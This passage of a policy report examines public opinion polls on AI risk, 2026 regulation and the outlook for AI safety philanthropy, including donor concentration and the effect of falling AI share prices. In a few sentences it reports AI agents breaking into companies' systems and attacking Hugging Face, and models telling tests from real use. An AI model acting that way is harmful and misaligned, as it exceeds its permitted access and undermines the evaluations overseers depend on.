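People can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned, given what is at stake. Roser reads the result as showing that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is fair, but it doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously enough to want action.

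Public First instead asked people to rate the risk on a scale. Of 2,064 American adults, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). The total, 63 per cent, is ten points below Quinnipiac's figure. Across the six countries, an average of 12 per cent chose "almost certainly". I doubt that one in six Americans really believes this, since people who did would probably behave differently. Some may have picked the strongest answer to show disapproval of the industry.

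The two polls also differed in method, since Quinnipiac called random phone numbers and Public First surveyed people online. Roser left out all polls that rely on online panels anyone can join, because they can badly exaggerate how common unusual opinions are. In one poll he cites, 20 per cent of young Americans agreed with an extreme claim about history, but only 3 per cent did when Pew asked a randomly recruited sample.

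YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose by 19 points among liberals in three years but did not change among conservatives, who had been slightly more worried than liberals in 2023. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers, but it has asked about the end of humanity since 2023, and any bias in the panel should affect the change in concern over time less than the level of concern in a given year.

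Other polls also show the parties moving apart. By June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a Harris survey of company reputations found that the parties held similar views of AI companies in 2024 but have since split. It connected the change to a new administration that favours rapid AI development. That is plausible, because many voters judge unfamiliar subjects by the positions of politicians they already trust or dislike.

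The partisan split has limits. In the Public First poll, equal shares of Republican and Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44 per cent wanted a pause in development and 40 per cent wanted it to continue.

### Good experiences and bad expectations

An October 2026 Harris poll seems to contradict all this. The poll, for Just Capital, an American nonprofit that ranks companies on issues the public cares about, found that people's own experience of AI was positive on balance.

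*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report on a survey by Elon University in May 2026, helps to explain the result. It found that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Most users were generally positive, saying for example that chatbots had helped them learn things or given them better advice than friends or family might have. Yet 69 per cent of adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, and 64 per cent thought it would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks.

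People can find a chatbot useful for planning a holiday and still think that the companies behind it are moving too fast. The clash with Quinnipiac is harder to explain, because Quinnipiac also asks about people's own daily lives. But Quinnipiac asks what AI *will* do, while Harris asked about experience so far, and a worker whom AI helps today may well expect it to take her job in three years.

Worry about AI rose even as more people used it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people, reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026. Majorities in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. Reports of good personal experiences with AI are therefore weak evidence that concern about it is about to fade, although they do suggest that few people want to give up their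 chatbots.

### A worry, but not a priority

Widespread concern about AI would matter less if nobody based their vote on it. The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 came soon after the summer's incidents, so they were a good test of how high AI ranked among voters' priorities.

AI ranked fairly low among voters' priorities for the 2026 US midterms. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84 per cent) but just ahead of environment and climate policy (41 per cent), which is not bad for an issue with a much shorter political history. AI was very important to 54 per cent of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34 per cent of those supporting Republicans.

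Polls that ask voters to rate a list of issues overstate concern about the minor ones, because respondents can call every issue very important. When Pew let voters say in their own words what they most wanted to hear candidates discuss, 29 per cent named economic problems. Ethics in government came second with 9 per cent, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the elections in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. AI was therefore named by at most 9 per cent. The same guide reported that a September Emerson College poll found AI regulation among the main factors in voters' decisions, along with the war with Iran, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration.

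This resembles what happened to pollution after the 1960s, when people stopped naming it as a top problem but still supported environmental protection. Unlike pollution, AI never ranked high among the problems people named.

Voters felt more strongly about data centres. In Pew's October report, 61 per cent said they disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8 per cent said they liked such leaders. Even Republican voters disliked such leaders by three to one. Gallup reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 48 per cent strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A candidate in autumn 2026 had more to gain from opposing a local data centre than from giving a speech about alignment.

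### Cooling in Washington and Brussels

Political cooling after Paris came mainly from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to block states from writing their own AI rules. The following March, the White House called on Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). The administration and the industry both argued that a patchwork of state rules would hurt growth. Small companies could reasonably worry about complying with fifty different laws. A single federal standard would solve that problem just as well as blocking state laws, but Congress had not passed one.

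The White House was fighting hard against AI regulation, which shows that the subject was still on the political agenda. The states kept legislating despite the order. California's law on safety frameworks took effect weeks after Trump signed the order. New York then completed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House still wanted help from Congress in March, which suggests that the order had not been enough.

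The clearest sign of cooling in Europe was a delay to the EU AI Act's special duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. A package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Critics of the Paris summit could fairly call this a victory for the innovation agenda.

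The EU's easing of the AI Act's high-risk duties is weaker evidence of lost interest in AI safety as this report defines it. Those duties mostly concern discrimination and faulty decisions in ordinary software. The Act covers severe risks in separate provisions on the most capable general-purpose models. The same amendments also banned AI-made intimate images of real people and AI-made child sexual abuse material, so European politicians were still responding to harms that voters could picture even as they eased requirements on business.

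### The return of the subject

Much of the renewed pressure came from inside the industry. AI company employees voiced concern in a letter in July 2026, and the September resignation at Anthropic followed. Then Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing external evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

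An essay by a chief executive gets more coverage than a report by a hundred scientists, partly because people don't expect a company to ask for limits on its own product. Sceptics could reply, as Vance did in Paris, that established companies ask for rules that protect them from competitors. Many voters would probably have agreed with the sceptics about motives, since 74 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for those companies, so most of those who distrusted the leaders still wanted the standards.

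Politicians from opposite ends of the political spectrum took up the subject. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race, but his close ally Steve Bannon also called for federal action. In Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen, who had promoted AI "gigafactories" in Paris, told the European Parliament that she favoured a more careful approach to the most powerful models. She announced talks with leading laboratories and work with other countries on evaluation and early warning.

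Trump also paid attention to the subject. On 19 September he announced a plan for a government AI force. Ten days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no penalty.

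The accord falls well short of the independent standards that most Americans want, but it suggests that politicians are still paying attention to safety. In February 2025 the vice president told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Nineteen months later the president held a signing ceremony for promises about controls and audits. The administration may have hoped to head off stricter laws, but that would suggest it still took the demand for them seriously.

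Congress did much less. The House of Representatives was in recess from September until November, and Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, judged that calls for federal action had produced little. A bill to ban superintelligence shows one senator's interest, but it would take hearings, votes and budgets to show interest from Congress as a whole.

### What people want done

The surveys have many more questions about rules, pace and data centres than about research. The answers to four of the questions suggest how much safety researchers could gain if politicians did what the public wants.

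| Demand | Share of Americans | Source | Likely effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | More need for tests and people to run them |
| Stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Evaluation becomes urgent |
| Slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | More time, but no extra money |
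| More government regulation | 74% think there is too little | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Depends on the rules |
| No AI data centre nearby | About 70% | Jones, May 2026 | None directly |

The two figures on pace are answers to one question with four options, so in total 77 per cent of people wanted companies to slow down or stop. Politico's poll offered only a pause or continued development, and 48 per cent of Americans chose the pause. Many people who want AI to slow down evidently don't want it to stop, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September.

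Public concern is most likely to lead to research through independent standards. If Congress required every frontier model to pass a test for deceiving its users, somebody would first have to design a test that works, which is difficult because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Such a law would create steady demand for evaluators, much as car safety rules created work for crash-test engineers. But legislators could also write a standard that companies can meet with paperwork. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures requires no new research, and the White House accord may lead mainly to that kind of auditing.

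The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about the autonomous systems that concern alignment researchers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A government guided by those answers would fund safety research on preventing misuse before alignment research, which deals with systems pursuing the wrong goals.

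Attention may have turned into research money in one case. Britain's extra money for its AI Security Institute and its plan for a rogue-agent unit came in October 2026, a few months after the first agent incidents became public. The timing suggests a connection, particularly for the new unit. But Coefficient Giving did not mention public opinion among the reasons for its much larger funding increase.

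The demands most popular with voters would do the least for research. Politicians can respond to fear of unemployment with retraining schemes or longer benefits, neither of which involves studying AI models. A county can refuse planning permission for a data centre. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* suggests most residents would support this, since 65 per cent of those polled in March opposed a data centre in their area. But the developer would then probably train the same model in another county, with the same safeguards.

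## What could still cause a downturn?

A long fall in AI share prices is probably the most likely cause of a future funding winter, because it would hurt several of the largest donors at once and shrink the fortunes the field hopes to draw on next. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but philanthropists expected to give so much that year that their giving would have to drop by about 69 per cent to return to its 2025 level. A shortage of experienced people and a political backlash against funders are slower dangers, and either could do harm while total funding still looks healthy.

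### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving provided $409 million of the $566 million on Manifund's list for 2025, or about 72 per cent. Its expected $1 billion for 2026 would be about 54 per cent of that year's total. The share falls because other funders expect to grow faster, though much of their growth is a forecast. Without Manifund's guess for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 62 per cent.

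Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient wrote that Good Ventures sometimes declines opportunities Coefficient considers outstanding, and that the kinds of work the foundation declines have gradually shifted. An organisation could therefore lose its main funder even if its work hasn't got worse.

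If Coefficient gave $500 million, half the expected amount, and every other funder gave what Manifund expects, the total would be $1.35 billion. That is 27 per cent below the expected total but still 2.4 times the 2025 figure, and it would not meet this report's test for a funding winter.

Many researchers could still lose their jobs. If Coefficient halved its funding, a group that gets 80 per cent of its budget from Coefficient would lose 40 per cent of its total budget, perhaps just after hiring on Coefficient's advice. Long grants would delay the damage for some groups. Redwood Research has a two-year grant and Epoch AI has a three-year grant, so both could keep paying salaries into 2028.

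Cuts by some donors could also reduce how much a group accepts from others. Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source. A group that raises $2 million elsewhere can then accept almost $2 million from Good Ventures. If the other donors cut their support to $1 million, the group has to break its own rule or give up about $1 million from Good Ventures too, which brings its total loss to nearly $2 million.

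Coefficient Giving shows no sign of wanting to cut back. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), written in March, Alexander Berger described Good Ventures as eager to give faster and said Coefficient was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

### What a fall in AI shares would do

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen 17.9 per cent, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 47.5 per cent of its value, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November. Six days later its shares traded 11 per cent below their offer price, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

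AI shares fell again on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter (Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026)). Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the accounting firm RSM, thought the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting (NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*). A slow decline could be worse for charities than a brief crash, because many new donors cannot sell their shares until spring 2027.

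Several of the main funders have wealth tied to AI:

- The OpenAI Foundation's fortune consists almost entirely of its stake in OpenAI.
- Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's founding donor, is one of Anthropic's notable investors, according to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024).
- Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but most of their fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.
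- Lightcone Commons relies on Tallinn and Moskovitz for much of its first round.
- Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, made his fortune at Google.

Outsiders don't know how much of this wealth is still in AI shares, so the second case deliberately assumes a severe cut. If all five funders halved their giving, the total would fall by 37 per cent to about $1.16 billion. They would have to cut their giving by 93 per cent to bring the total back to its 2025 level.

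| Case | Total left ($ millions) | Fall from expected 2026 total | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving halves its giving | 1,350 | 27% | 2.4 times |
| Coefficient Giving stops altogether | 850 | 54% | 1.5 times |
| Five funders with AI-linked wealth halve theirs | 1,160 | 37% | About twice |
| The same five cut by 93% | 566 | 69% | The same |

These calculations start from a generous forecast and ignore overlaps between funders, so the real margin is smaller. They also assume that giving falls only when a donor decides to cut it, but a foundation that gives away a fixed share of its assets each year would automatically halve its giving if its assets halved.

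The richest donors could keep giving even if their wealth fell sharply, though. The OpenAI Foundation promised $1 billion in grants within a year, about 0.6 per cent of what its stake in OpenAI was worth at the end of 2025. It could lose most of its wealth and still keep that promise, provided it could turn some shares into cash, so its giving would depend more on its willingness than on its ability.

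### What Anthropic's listing could add

Anthropic's listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Its 5,300 employees have combined holdings of $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

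Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, 5% of that $37 billion would be enough to match everything philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

How much of the founders' pledge reaches AI safety depends less on Anthropic's share price than on how much they actually give and to which causes. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the pledge would still be worth about $11 billion, or six years of AI safety philanthropy at the 2026 rate. But the founders have not said how much of the money is for AI safety, and charities for the global poor and for animals are hoping for it too. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

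Anthropic's new fund may add little to outside safety research. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, with another 2 per cent at the board's discretion for every 50 per cent rise in its value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggested using the fund for donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers. It explained that the company does its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the fund, the founders' pledge and the matching of staff gifts together bring the share of Anthropic set aside for public purposes to about 20 per cent. That is a huge sum, but "public purposes" is such a broad term that little of the money may go to safety research.

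The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argued that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the case for auditing grew stronger. Whether the case grows stronger depends on why the shares fall. Safety research could decline if AI stops improving, but if AI keeps improving while investors worry about debt, researchers face the same dangers with less money.

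The causes of the autumn's losses seem more financial than technological. CNA blamed the rising cost of AI, heavily debt-funded expansion, and Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which investors expected to bring more regulation. If regulation does lower AI share prices, safety campaigners who win stricter laws may also reduce their own donors' wealth.

### The collapse of FTX

The field has lost a large donor before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund to pay for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. By September it had committed roughly $160 million, only part of it for AI. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably never be paid.

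The administrators of the bankrupt company could also ask charities to return money they had already received, and Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruism projects, later agreed to repay about $27 million. Effective altruists try to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others, and many early donors to AI safety belonged to the movement. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known supporters, and his fraud conviction and 25-year prison sentence damaged its reputation.

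Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) paused most new grants for work on long-term risks while it reconsidered its standards. FTX's collapse left more applicants competing for Open Philanthropy's money, which also hurt people who had never had an FTX grant.

The damage to the field as a whole did not last long. Stephen McAleese's estimates of full-time staff rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. This was partly luck, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the boom that followed brought the field new attention and richer supporters.

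Funding lost in a crash of AI shares would probably be harder to replace than the funding lost when FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried's fortune depended mainly on cryptocurrency, so other donors' AI wealth could grow while his disappeared. In a crash of AI shares, the donors who might replace the lost funding would be losing money too. FTX is therefore a reassuring precedent for the loss of one donor, but a poor guide to what would happen if several cut back at once.

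Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety organisations may want to follow that advice, but their field got 72 per cent of its philanthropic money from one funder in 2025.

### Can the researchers stay independent?

Donors with AI fortunes could also weaken safety research while paying for more of it. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault that would delay Anthropic's next model by several months. Legal experts told NPR that stock market pressure may discourage the company from such delays. An Anthropic employee who funds the evaluator would also lose money on the delay. Even if she never mentioned this, the evaluator might soften the report to avoid losing her support. Politicians could more easily dismiss even an honest report if they knew who had paid for it.

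Redwood Research shows how these interests overlap. OpenAI brought it in after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Nobody has shown that this funding affected the findings, but Coefficient's chief executive still had to insist in an interview that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

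In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a policy that addresses part of this problem. When it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, its standard practice is now to donate the shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it keeps no financial interest in the companies. For example, if it invested in a start-up that sells safety tests and then supported groups that want a law requiring such tests, any profit the law brought on those shares would go to the foundation to buy mosquito nets.

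These investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so the policy is a real sacrifice. But it covers only companies in which Coefficient invests to further its mission. It doesn't change where Coefficient's donors got their fortunes or apply to the Anthropic employees who may soon give through Coefficient.

The Astralis Foundation is stricter. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. Its expected $100 million for 2026 is about 5 per cent of the philanthropic total, so the field would be much smaller if it accepted money only on these terms.

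### More money than people

A shortage of people could prevent new money from doing much good. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, so a budget of $1 billion would be about $23 million per person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has roughly one full-time employee for an expected $40 million.

Funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor, and its calls for proposals were running late. The delays may have other causes, but these teams are so small that one departure can delay a lot of funding.

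Senior researchers are scarce too. A new laboratory needs people who can judge which experiments are promising and who have time to supervise beginners. If McAleese's estimate for 2022 is about right, at most about 400 people have worked full-time in the field continuously since then. Philanthropists can triple a budget in a year, much faster than the field can train senior researchers.

AI companies can pay these people far more than nonprofits can. Based on NPR's figures, the average Anthropic employee holds about $44 million in shares, though early employees probably hold much more than most. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, was advertising engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000. A researcher who joins Anthropic's alignment team stays in the field, but outside groups lose someone who could have checked the company's work.

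Wealth from AI companies could eventually help nonprofits hire. Once employees can sell their shares, some will be rich enough to take a lower salary or start their own organisation. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at leading AI companies could do more good that way, and it is offering to fund them. A long fall in share prices would leave fewer employees rich, but would also help nonprofits compete with company pay.

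Some people worry about the opposite, that donors are already giving money faster than anyone can use it well. Lightcone Commons first planned a round of $15–25 million and now expects to grant about $45 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its 2026 main round, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year.

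Too much money could lead to a winter a few years later. If funders accept weaker projects in order to spend their budgets, a critic in 2029 may find that several billion dollars produced little. Donors might then cut funding, as British science funders did after Lighthill's report on AI.

Coefficient replies that it puts results ahead of moving money when the two conflict. In 2025 it claimed that it could usually direct outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This suggests that excellent projects still needed money, but also that Good Ventures' marginal grants were achieving much less. Coefficient was trying to recruit donors when it made the claim, so it had an incentive to be optimistic.

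Small grants offer better evidence that good projects lack funding, since grantmaking.ai could fund little more than a third of the applications its reviewers endorsed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. A shortage of small grants does not prove that one new laboratory can spend $160 million well. Funders that want to avoid waste could give more of their money to small projects, but someone has to read each application.

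### A backlash against the funders

Coefficient's early links to effective altruism helped it take AI safety seriously years before most funders did, but also made it a target for critics in the industry who think safety fears are overstated. Berger told Smith that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point".

The concentration of money makes such attacks more effective. A politician who persuades voters that Coefficient is partisan can dismiss most of the field's research on that basis, and officials may then avoid hiring the researchers or using their tests. Coefficient acknowledged part of this problem in its 2025 appeal. It said that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy are not a good fit for Good Ventures, and that groups on the right benefit from funders who are recognisably on the right. Money from other donors would therefore reduce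 the political risk as well as the financial one.

Disputes at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 showed how fear of controversy can affect grants. Freedom, one of three tracks in the fund's main round, ended up with $31 million after an estimate of $2–4 million. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, admitted that some evaluators had reacted with a backlash. The company also said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

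It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. They could only advise, although the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested they could veto a grant. One of them, FAR.AI, has received money from the fund and was commenting on other applicants even though it may compete for future grants itself.

On 3 October, the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing it. It said he had made public statements that were "objectionable" and contrary to its values.

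A funder has good reason to refuse to fund people who call for violence, since one such grant could discredit hundreds of others. The rule about inflaming debate is harder to apply fairly. An accurate warning that a product could kill people may well inflame debate, and researchers who depend on grants might keep quiet. So far the disputes have cost the field little money. The fund has reduced its published total for the round by about $1.4 million, or 2 per cent, and has not said the disputes were the reason.

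### If the incidents stop

Politicians became more interested in AI safety after AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026. If developers learn to contain their agents and 2027 passes without major incidents, that interest could fade in the way Downs described. Safety work that succeeds in preventing incidents could therefore reduce politicians' interest in funding it.

A weak economy could speed up a downturn in AI safety funding. American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November 2026, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December to control inflation. Governments under economic pressure may postpone research spending that few voters would miss. If people blame AI for the lost jobs, AI will stay in the news, but they will probably want help for workers more than alignment research.

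A quiet year would probably affect public concern less, because most of the recent growth in negative opinion came before the incidents and had more to do with jobs. Coefficient bases its plans mainly on how soon it expects transformative AI, so it has little reason to cut its giving when the headlines stop. The danger is greater for projects that politicians have promised but not yet funded. UK AISI has a planned budget until 2029/30 and could keep testing models through a quiet year or two, while its American counterpart has to ask Congress for money every year.
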